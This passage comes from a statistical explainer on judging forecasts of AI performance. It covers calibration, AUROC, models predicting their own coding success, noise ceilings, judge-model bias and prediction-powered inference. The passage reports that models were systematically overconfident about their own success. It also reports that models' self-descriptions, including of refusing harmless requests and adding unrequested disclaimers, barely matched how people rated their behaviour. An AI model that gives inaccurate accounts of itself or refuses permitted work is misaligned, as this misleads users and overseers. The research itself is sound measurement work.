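Recalibration replaces each forecast with the past success rate for forecasts of that value. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.5 becomes 0.4. Calibration error falls to zero, resolution stays at 0.0225, and the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.225.

This recalibration keeps the tasks in the same order, so AUROC stays at about 0.65. Any recalibration that always turns a higher forecast into a higher value also preserves the order. Examples are subtracting a constant and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression can change the order slightly because it creates ties by giving merged cases the same value. Recalibrating each benchmark or target separately can change the order across the pooled cases, but not within each group.

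Recalibration therefore can't fix a predictor that fails to separate successes from failures. It can only move the forecasts toward the base rate. A predictor with good discrimination and poor calibration is easier to fix, but only for a user who already has some scores for the target. The user also has to test the correction on new cases, because, as *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) shows, isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, however bad the original forecasts were.

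### Models forecasting their own success at coding

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether Llama, GPT and Claude models from 2024 and 2025 could predict their own success at programming.

In the simplest experiment, each model read 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and estimated the probability that it would solve each one. The prompt warned that failure would have serious consequences. The models attempted the tasks in separate runs. The researchers switched off extended reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before forecasting. Every model was overconfident, but most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and had higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

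Another experiment tested whether feedback would help. A model received nine contracts in sequence, each for one Python task, and estimated its probability of success before accepting or declining each one. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, and earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt. The researchers built 512 sequences from tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed, so that each contract had a 50% chance of success. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that predicted perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

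Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as the sequence went on, reaching the ideal rate of about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Several other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. Their AUROC rose only slightly, so the extra profit came mainly from declining more contracts rather than from better discrimination. On the ninth contract, all the models still overestimated their average chance of success, even though about half of the tasks they had attempted could be expected to fail.

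Sonnet 3.5's forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues found that every model's decisions closely fitted a rule of accepting contracts above a cutoff in stated probability and declining those below it. Raising the cutoff can compensate for overconfidence without changing the forecasts. A user can do the same by working out from past results how high a forecast must be for a task to be worth attempting.

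A model's stated probabilities do not always match its decisions. Ghosh and colleagues let small Qwen models answer or pass on each question, with 1 point for a correct answer, a 2-point deduction for an incorrect one and nothing for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. When asked for a number, the models had stated at least 90% confidence on most questions, but they passed on 27% of those. The confidence ranking also changed with the response format. Confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.13 with confidence expressed in one of five phrases. A calibration result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and scale, and another prompt may need its own test.

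Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems in existing software. The models could use up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after the work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, then fell as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they failed to solve. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

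### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from different stages on harder software tasks. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions change about 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate run of each model estimated the chance of success.

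Before the work began, the predictor could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. After the work, it could also read the finished change. In a variant of this later stage, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating. The table shows the average estimates and, for the forecasts made before the work, the Brier score. The last column, calculated from the actual success rates, gives the Brier score for always forecasting the base rate.

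| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs | Brier score, before | Brier score, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Kaddour and colleagues emphasise Gemini's forecast of 77% after the work, when the actual rate was 22%. Its forecasts before the work were even further off, at 99%. Always forecasting 100% would give a Brier score of 0.78, almost the same as Gemini's 0.77. Both before the work and after looking for bugs, all three models scored worse than they would have by always forecasting their base rates.

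Before the work began, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. It was lower for all three after they read the finished change without being told to look for bugs. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes a predictor give less weight to the task's difficulty. But with only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 ran from 0.50 to 0.75, and none of the differences between stages was statistically significant.

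The instruction to look for bugs lowered the estimates, which brings them closer to the actual rate whether or not the predictor finds any real bugs. If it does find real bugs, its estimates should fall more on failed tasks than on successful ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the instruction added almost no information. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates calibrated them much better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30 with the instruction, but it could not raise GPT's AUROC, which was only 0.58. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests that looking for bugs helped it tell them apart, though this difference could also be chance.

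A predictor's average estimate can move closer to the true success rate even as its estimates get worse at separating successes from failures. When the predictor saw the first quarter of Claude's work, its average estimate was 58%, compared with a true rate of 27%. The average fell to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. But the estimates fell more on successful tasks (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

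### Forecasting the results of machine-learning experiments

The outcomes in the coding studies were either success or failure. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) instead studied predictions of how much a proposed change to a machine-learning program would raise or lower its score. Such predictions matter when an AI system has to choose between experiments that take a long time to run.

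The researchers started with working programs for eight past competitions, including one on identifying dog breeds and one on predicting taxi fares. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented changes to these programs. Half the proposals were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable, so that the outcomes would vary in both directions. After the researchers removed failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 of the 288 proposals remained. To put all eight competitions on one scale, they divided each score change by the standard deviation of the score changes in that competition.

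Those three models, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, then forecast the new score. Their input was the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49. R² is the square of the Pearson correlation, the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Opus 5.5 also forecast the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas. Many of the errors were on ideas that hardly changed the score, where the direction may depend on chance.

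Results varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on identifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, and raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest. The researchers found no sign that models favoured their own ideas. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other predictors rated them (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

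Bansal and colleagues also concluded that every model systematically underestimates the size of changes. For each model, they fitted a line to predict its forecasts from the outcomes, and the slope was always below 1. The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so an idea that improved the score by 2 standard deviations had an average forecast of about 1.2 standard deviations.

### Two regression lines, two questions

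A slope below 1 on this line isn't evidence of miscalibration. Even a calibrated predictor has one unless it is perfect. Suppose the effect of an idea is the sum of a part that anyone could foresee and a part that is luck, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The best possible forecast is the foreseeable part:

| Foreseeable part | Luck | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
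| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

When the forecast is +1, the outcomes are +2 and 0, which average +1. When it is −1, the outcomes are −2 and 0, which average −1, so the forecasts are calibrated. But when the outcome is +2, the forecast is only +1, and regressing forecasts on outcomes gives a slope of 0.5. The largest outcomes look underestimated because they include good luck that no predictor could have foreseen.

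If a predictor is calibrated, the regression line that predicts outcomes from its forecasts has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too spread out, so large forecasts tend to be followed by smaller changes. A slope above 1 means they are too close together.

The published figures are enough to calculate this slope. If r is the correlation, and s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes, then:

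slope of forecasts on outcomes = r × s_f / s_o

slope of outcomes on forecasts = r × s_o / s_f

Multiplying the two gives r², which is R². The calibration slope is therefore R² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues published:

| Predictor | R² | Right direction | Published slope | Calibration slope (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
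| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five calibration slopes are below 1, so the forecasts were if anything too spread out. When Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. A calibrated predictor with the same R² would have had a published slope of 0.49, lower than Opus 5.5's 0.61.

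These calculated slopes are approximate. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.90 for Opus 5.5, but it assumes the ideas are independent, and many built on earlier ones. The slope also pools eight competitions and could be different within each. The researchers ran each idea only once, but random variation between training runs is less of a concern. It spreads out the outcomes and flattens the published line, but on average it doesn't change the calibration slope.

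The choice of line matters when correcting the forecasts. Someone who took the published slope as a sign that Opus 5.5's forecasts are too small might divide them by 0.61. If the forecasts and outcomes have the same average, this would raise the mean squared error from about 0.54 to 1.04, on a scale where always forecasting the average change scores 1. Multiplying the forecasts by 0.80 instead would lower the error to 0.51.

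## Human ratings and judge models as the criterion

The measures of order and calibration described so far treat the criterion as the truth. Scores from a test with a fixed answer key are close to the truth, but many scores come from people or judge models, and both make errors. Random errors in the criterion make a good predictor look worse than it is, while errors shared by the predictor and the criterion can make the predictor look better.

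### How noise limits a correlation

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

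In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how random error weakens, or attenuates, a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of predictions × reliability of criterion)

To see why, suppose only the criterion contains random error. The errors are unrelated to the predictions, so on average they don't change the covariance between predictions and scores, which is the numerator of the correlation. But they increase the standard deviation of the scores, which is in the denominator, by a factor of 1/√reliability. The correlation is therefore multiplied by √reliability.

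A perfect predictor has a true correlation of 1, but the highest correlation it can be expected to reach with human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability, called the noise ceiling. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared language models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their behaviour. The ratings of how wordy each model was had a reliability of 0.31, which gives a ceiling of √0.31, or about 0.56. The models' own descriptions correlated 0.40 with those ratings, about 71% of the ceiling.

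Contreras estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and correlating the halves across models. Half the ratings are noisier than all of them, so the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts the result upward. In its general form, the formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

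In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained raters scored how well language models interpreted remarks from interviews with teachers. One rater's accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.55. Averaging three raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.78 and the noise ceiling from 0.74 to 0.88. By the Spearman-Brown formula, collecting four times as many wordiness ratings would raise their reliability from 0.31 to 0.64 and the ceiling from 0.56 to 0.80.

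The reliability estimate has to be for the same scores that are used in the correlation. In Contreras's study, agreement on individual responses ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the five traits, but each model's average had a reliability of 0.31 to 0.62. When the study compares models, the reliability of the averages is the relevant one.

### When correcting for noise is unsafe

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. For wordiness, this raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. The correction is most useful for deciding whether noise could explain a weak result, and least safe when the reliability is low or poorly known. When reliability is estimated from 25 models, the true value could easily be 0.20, which would give a corrected correlation of 0.89, or 0.45, which would give 0.60.

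Correction doesn't make a result more certain either. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by the ceiling gives −0.32 to 1.25, so the corrected value could still be zero, and the upper end is above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

The correction can't be made when the reliability estimate is negative, because it requires the square root of that estimate. Contreras also looked at only the four prompts written to bring out one particular trait, and the estimated reliability of the human ratings on those prompts was −0.01. These ratings contained almost no usable information about differences between models, so their observed correlation of −0.42 with the models' self-descriptions is very weak evidence that the two are opposed.

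Using a reliability figure from another study is risky. Reliability falls when the cases are similar, because the true scores vary less while the errors stay the same size. A figure calculated from a mixture of weak and strong systems would be too high for a comparison among the strongest.

The formula also assumes the errors are random. If a grader always prefers long answers, the formula counts that preference as part of the true score. A judge model can repeat its grades almost perfectly and still have a bias like this.

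### Correlation is not agreement

A judge model is usually tested by comparing its grades with human ones, but correlation alone doesn't detect grades that are consistently too high or too low. In the earlier comparison of three predictors, predictor A had a correlation of 1 although all its predictions were 4 points too high. A judge model with the same error would rank answers in the same order as people do but pass many that people would fail.

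Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders give the same grade, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge model each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 84. If each had chosen its 90 at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had passed only 50 answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

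Plain kappa counts close grades as a complete disagreement, which is too strict for a scale from 1 to 10. Weighted kappa gives them partial credit. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats the grades as numbers and measures how much of their variation comes from differences between the answers. One version ignores a constant gap between graders, and another counts it as error. For predictor A and the actual scores, the first version gives 1 and the second gives 0.24, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the study names the version.

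*Judge's Verdict*, the comparison of 54 judge models mentioned earlier, used kappa for its second test. Three trained annotators and the judge models compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.801. A judge model counted as human-like if its average kappa with the annotators was within one standard deviation of that figure. Of the 36 models that had passed the correlation test, 23 were within this range, four were above it and nine were below it. GPT-4o was among the nine, with a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728.

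The kappa values are easier to interpret than the labels. The number of models that pass depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 27 to 33 if the cutoff is widened to 1.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of humans, and the researchers recalculated it for each judge model. Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher kappa than GPT-5-chat (0.730 against 0.720) but was more standard deviations away from the humans (2.73 against 1.85).

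The four models that agreed with people more than people agreed with one another are not necessarily better judges. The study suggests that they may be more reliable, or may miss subtleties over which people reasonably differ. The attenuation formula shows how greater reliability could produce this result. If two people's grades correlate at only 0.64 because of random errors, a judge model that applied the same standards without such errors could correlate at 0.80 with each of them. In any case, the margins were small, and the highest kappa was 0.813.

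On a more subjective task, Han and colleagues found that a judge model's scores matched people's more closely in ranking than in value. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 interview excerpts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them all, and people rated a sample of 60. Claude's average scores ranked the models similarly to people's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60, although with five models that could easily be chance. But Claude's average was higher than people's for every model, by a mean of 0.91 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

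Some of the disagreement was systematic. The judge model marked down interpretations that went beyond the speaker's literal words, even when people thought them accurate, and gave full marks to some that repeated the topic but missed the point. It gave 59 of the 60 answers the top score for coherence, so that score barely distinguished the answers.

### When the predictor and the judge share an error

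Suppose a judge model's grades depend equally on an answer's quality and its length, quality and length are uncorrelated, and human ratings depend only on quality. The judge model's grades will then correlate 0.71 with the human ratings. A predictor that forecasts only length will also correlate 0.71 with the judge model's grades, but its correlation with the human ratings will be zero.

Testing the predictor against the judge model, and the judge model against people, is therefore not enough. If the two correlations are a and b, the correlation between the predictor and the human ratings can be anywhere in this range:

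a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

If the predictor correlates 0.8 with the judge model and the judge model correlates 0.9 with people, the predictor's correlation with people could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. If both correlations are 0.71, it could be anywhere from about 0 to 1.

Shared errors are plausible when the predictor and the judge are both language models, because they are trained on similar text in similar ways. Training a predictor on a judge model's grades makes shared errors more likely, since the predictor can learn the judge's errors along with its standards. A judge model may also grade its own writing more favorably. Averaging several judge models reduces the errors that differ between them but leaves the ones they share. Agreement among judges can't reveal a shared bias either, so detecting one requires a different kind of criterion, such as human ratings or a word count.

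### How 25 models described themselves

Contreras's study used all three kinds of criterion. It covered 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Earlier studies had mostly used personality tests written for humans, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour might have meant only that human traits don't suit language models. Of the 300 items, 240 asked a model to rate a statement about its typical behaviour from 1 to 5, and 60 asked it to choose a response to a scenario. Each model answered every item 30 times, in separate conversations.

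A statistical analysis of the 240 ratings found five groups of items that tended to vary together, and 100 items were clear enough to keep. The groups correspond to five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scores were very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items for one trait agree, was at least 0.93 for all five, and each model's scores hardly changed between its first 15 and last 15 runs.

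To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary user requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people made 906 ratings of 300 of these responses, each covering all five traits. Three judge models each rated every response except those from their own developer's models. The study tests whether a model's description of itself predicts how others will rate it, since the rated models did not explicitly forecast their ratings.

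| Trait | Self-description and humans | Self-description and judge models | Humans and judge models | Reliability of human ratings | Self-description and humans, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
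| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

Self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). For four of the five traits, noise explains little of this low correlation. This is clearest for guardedness, which had the most reliable human ratings, with a noise ceiling of about 0.78. People and judge models largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' own descriptions did not match those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded than average.

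Verbosity was the partial exception, but the self-descriptions still correlated only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. This comparison used no raters, but the questionnaire's definition of verbosity also covered habits such as disclaimers and offers to continue.

For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Someone who tested them only against judge models would have concluded that they worked fairly well. The human ratings were noisier, but correcting for that raises their correlation only to 0.26. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the match with the judge models. Contreras suggests that the models may share a learned idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

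Contreras calls the evidence for this suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.042 in a single test, which would not be significant after correcting for having five traits to choose from. A stricter analysis tested whether one common quality could account for all three sets of scores. If so, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least 0.32, the product of the other two correlations. The observed correlation of 0.18 was lower, but the interval for the difference included zero. An earlier version of the analysis had appeared to rule out a single common quality, until Contreras corrected an error in how some items were scored.

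With only 25 models, the intervals for single traits were wide, and models from the same developer are not fully independent. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The questionnaire format may also be part of the problem. On matched topics, models' ratings of statements were unrelated to their choices in scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.07. High consistency within one format therefore didn't carry over to the other, although both ask the model about itself.

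Noise in human ratings can also make a judge model look more biased than it is. The judge models' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras attributes this to judge models' known tendency to rely on length, but much of the gap could come from noise in the human ratings, since dividing 0.44 by the human ceiling of 0.56 gives 0.79. This estimate is rough because people rated only some of the responses.

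### Expectations and human ratings

Human ratings can be used to check judge models, but they are also biased. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether what people are told about a model changes how they rate it. Each of 162 participants worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before starting, they saw a page with the name and capability scores of a model from the same company. The page described the model they would actually use for a third of the participants, a stronger model for another third, and a weaker model for the rest.

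The participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. They rated the model before and after the session. GPT-5 graded their work without being told which model they had used or what they had been told about it.

Before the session, participants who had seen the stronger description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not eliminate it. The description had no clear effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model's real capability.

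Morabito and colleagues also asked what predicted the change in each participant's ratings. The quality of the work predicted very little of it, with standardised effects of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Whether the model had met the participant's expectations was a stronger predictor, with effects of 0.47 and 0.50. This is not very surprising, since people who say that a model exceeded their expectations will probably raise their opinion of it. The weak link with quality is more informative, but it depends on how well GPT-5 measured quality.

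To check this, three people rated 54 pieces of work from each task. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another, with average correlations of 0.301 and 0.298. But the first figure compares GPT-5 with the average of three people, and the second compares individuals. An average is less noisy, so GPT-5 had an easier test. The attenuation and Spearman-Brown formulas give a fairer benchmark, namely how well one more human rater would be expected to correlate with the average of the three:

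| Task | GPT-5 and the average of three people | Two individual people | One more person and the average of three (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Application message | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Funny phrases | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as another person on the picture task, which had a fixed image to match. On the other two tasks, its correlations were less than half those expected of another person. These figures are imprecise. With 54 pieces of work, the interval for the correlation of 0.17 runs from about −0.10 to 0.42, which includes both no relationship and human-level agreement.

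Noisy grades would weaken any measured link between the quality of the work and the change in ratings, so the near-zero effects don't prove that users ignore quality. The grades did contain some information, because they were higher for more capable models. The effect of the descriptions on the ratings is more secure, since it doesn't depend on GPT-5.

A predictor tested against user ratings can score well by sharing the raters' errors. If users rate a famous model highly because of its reputation, a predictor can forecast their ratings from that reputation without any information about how well the model performs. Hiding the model's name from raters reduces this risk, though some raters may still recognise a model by its style.

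### Correcting a judge model with a small human sample

Collecting enough human ratings for a precise result is expensive, and using a judge model alone risks a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any situation with a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions of the same quantity. Here the judge model's grades are the machine predictions, and the quantity of interest is the average error of a predictor's forecasts:

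corrected error = (average error against the judge model, large sample) − (average of error against the judge model minus error against people, small sample)

Suppose a predictor forecasts how people will rate answers from 1 to 10. A judge model grades 2,000 answers, and the forecasts average 0.2 points above its grades. People and the judge model both grade another 100 answers, chosen at random. On these, the forecasts average 0.3 points above the judge model's grades and 1.2 points above the human ratings, so the judge model's grades are on average 0.9 points too high. The corrected error is 0.2 − (0.3 − 1.2) = 1.1, so the predictor overestimates human ratings by about 1.1 points. Comparing the forecasts with the judge model's grades alone misses most of this error because those grades are also too high.

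The 95% interval has to allow for chance in both samples:

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / small sample + variance of errors against the judge model / large sample)

If those variances are 1 and 5, the margin is 1.96 × √(1/100 + 5/2,000), or 0.22, and the interval is 0.88 to 1.32. With only the 100 human ratings, and a variance of 4 for the errors against them, the margin would be 0.39. Matching the combined estimate's margin would take about 320 human ratings.

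The same method works for absolute errors, squared errors and Brier scores, as long as the analyst calculates each error in the small sample twice, once with the human rating and once with the judge model's grade. For right-or-wrong grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected success rate is right on average for any sample size. A poor judge model doesn't bias the result, but it can make the interval wider than human ratings alone would. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by giving the judge model's grades less weight when they are less informative.

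Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what a judge model is worth with this weighting:

equivalent human ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human ratings, N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between measurements made with the judge model and with people. In the example, ρ² for the two sets of errors is 0.8, so 100 human ratings would be worth about 420. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the effort is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each human rating worth about one and a half. They also suggest that a judge model with ρ² below 0.2 adds almost nothing.

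The correction can still be necessary when the judge model agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, with simulated data, an AI tool for practising job interviews wrote feedback on 60 practice sessions under two sets of instructions, and a judge model graded both versions. The judge model gave longer answers higher scores, and the better version wrote shorter ones. As a result, its scores showed almost no difference between the versions (−0.08 points out of 25), although its ICC with human ratings was 0.83. Correcting the comparison with 15 human-rated items per version gave the better version an advantage of 1.43 points, close to the true value of 1.5. The ICC was high because the judge model's scores separated good answers from bad ones overall, but its bias towards length put the better version at a disadvantage.

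Arawjo also simulated comparisons with no real difference. For many measures of agreement, false findings were most common when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, a range usually considered excellent. A likely reason is that even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge model has little random error.

The correction requires the analyst to choose the answers for human rating at random. Picking the ones where the judge model seems unsure would give a misleading estimate of its usual error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which cases are rated next. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the machine predictions must not depend on the data used for the analysis. Someone who adjusts the judge model's instructions until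 it matches the 100 human ratings will underestimate its errors on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition compared, and treats 15 as the minimum.

The method corrects an average, so it can't show which individual grades are wrong. It also treats the human ratings as correct, so if a model's reputation raised them all by half a point, the corrected estimate would be half a point too high.

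## Skill beyond a simple baseline

A predictor that identifies which items are hard for every system will rank almost any target's scores fairly well, so a good correlation alone does not show skill.

Suppose a predictor forecasts a target's scores on five benchmarks that other systems have already taken:

| Benchmark | Target's score | Forecast | Other systems' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 85 |
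| B | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| E | 15 | 30 | 25 |

The forecasts and the average of the other systems' scores both have a correlation of 0.98 with the target's scores, but the average has a smaller mean error (6 points, compared with 8 for the forecasts). Someone who already has the other systems' scores would gain nothing by using the forecasts instead.

### Skill scores

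A skill score compares the predictor's error with the error of a baseline, which is a simpler forecast of the same cases:

skill = 1 − predictor's error / baseline's error

A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. The error can be the mean absolute error, the mean squared error or the Brier score, as long as both forecasts use the same one. In the example, the predictor has a mean error of 8. Always forecasting the target's average score of 55 gives a mean error of 24, so the predictor's skill over that baseline is 1 − 8/24, or 0.67. Forecasting the other systems' average gives a mean error of 6, so the predictor's skill over that baseline is 1 − 8/6, or −0.33. A skill score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the baseline.

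Unlike a correlation, a skill score penalises forecasts that are all too high or too low. Predictor A in the earlier comparison had a correlation of 1, but each of its predictions was 4 points too high, so its mean squared error was 16. Always forecasting the average outcome would have given an error of 2, so Predictor A's skill was −7. When skill is calculated from mean squared error and the baseline is the average outcome, it can't exceed the squared correlation. It equals the squared correlation only if the line that predicts outcomes from forecasts has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

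The constant forecast that is hardest to beat is the average if a study measures squared error, and the median if it measures absolute error. For scores of 10, 80, 85, 90 and 95, always forecasting the average of 72 gives a mean absolute error of 24.8, while always forecasting the median of 85 gives 19. A study that reports absolute errors but uses the average as its baseline can therefore make a predictor look more skilful than it is.

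### Partial correlation

A predictor can lose to a baseline and still contain information that the baseline lacks, in which case a combination of the two might beat either one. Partial correlation tests for this. It removes from both the predictions and the scores whatever a straight line based on the baseline could account for, and correlates what is left:

partial correlation = (r_ps − r_pb × r_sb) / √[(1 − r_pb²) × (1 − r_sb²)]

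Here r_ps is the correlation between predictions and scores, r_pb between predictions and baseline, and r_sb between scores and baseline. For the five benchmarks above, the partial correlation is −0.12, but five cases are too few to draw a conclusion.

Two predictors with the same ordinary correlation can have very different partial correlations after controlling for the baseline. Suppose both predictors correlate 0.6 with the target's scores, and the baseline correlates 0.7 with those scores. The partial correlation is only 0.09 for a predictor that correlates 0.8 with the baseline, but 0.49 for one that correlates 0.4 with the baseline.

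A noisy baseline makes a predictor look more skilful than it is. Suppose a predictor knows only how easy each item is for systems in general. If its predictions correlate 0.8 with true easiness and the target's scores correlate 0.7 with true easiness, the predictions and scores correlate 0.56. Controlling for a perfect measure of easiness would reduce this correlation to 0. Controlling for an average over a few systems, with a reliability of 0.6, would reduce it only to 0.34, because the noisy average removes only part of the effect of easiness. Averaging over more systems reduces this bias.

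### Baselines from weak to strong

The table lists five baselines, roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Baseline | What it forecasts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same value for every case | An overall average or success rate |
| Target's past average | The same value for every item, but different values for different targets | The target's scores on other items |
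| Input only | A value that depends on the item but not on the target | The item, and usually past scores to learn from |
| Cross-model mean | The average score of other systems on the item | Their results on that item |
| Matrix completion | A score based on the target's pattern of strengths | Other systems' results on the item, and some of the target's results elsewhere |

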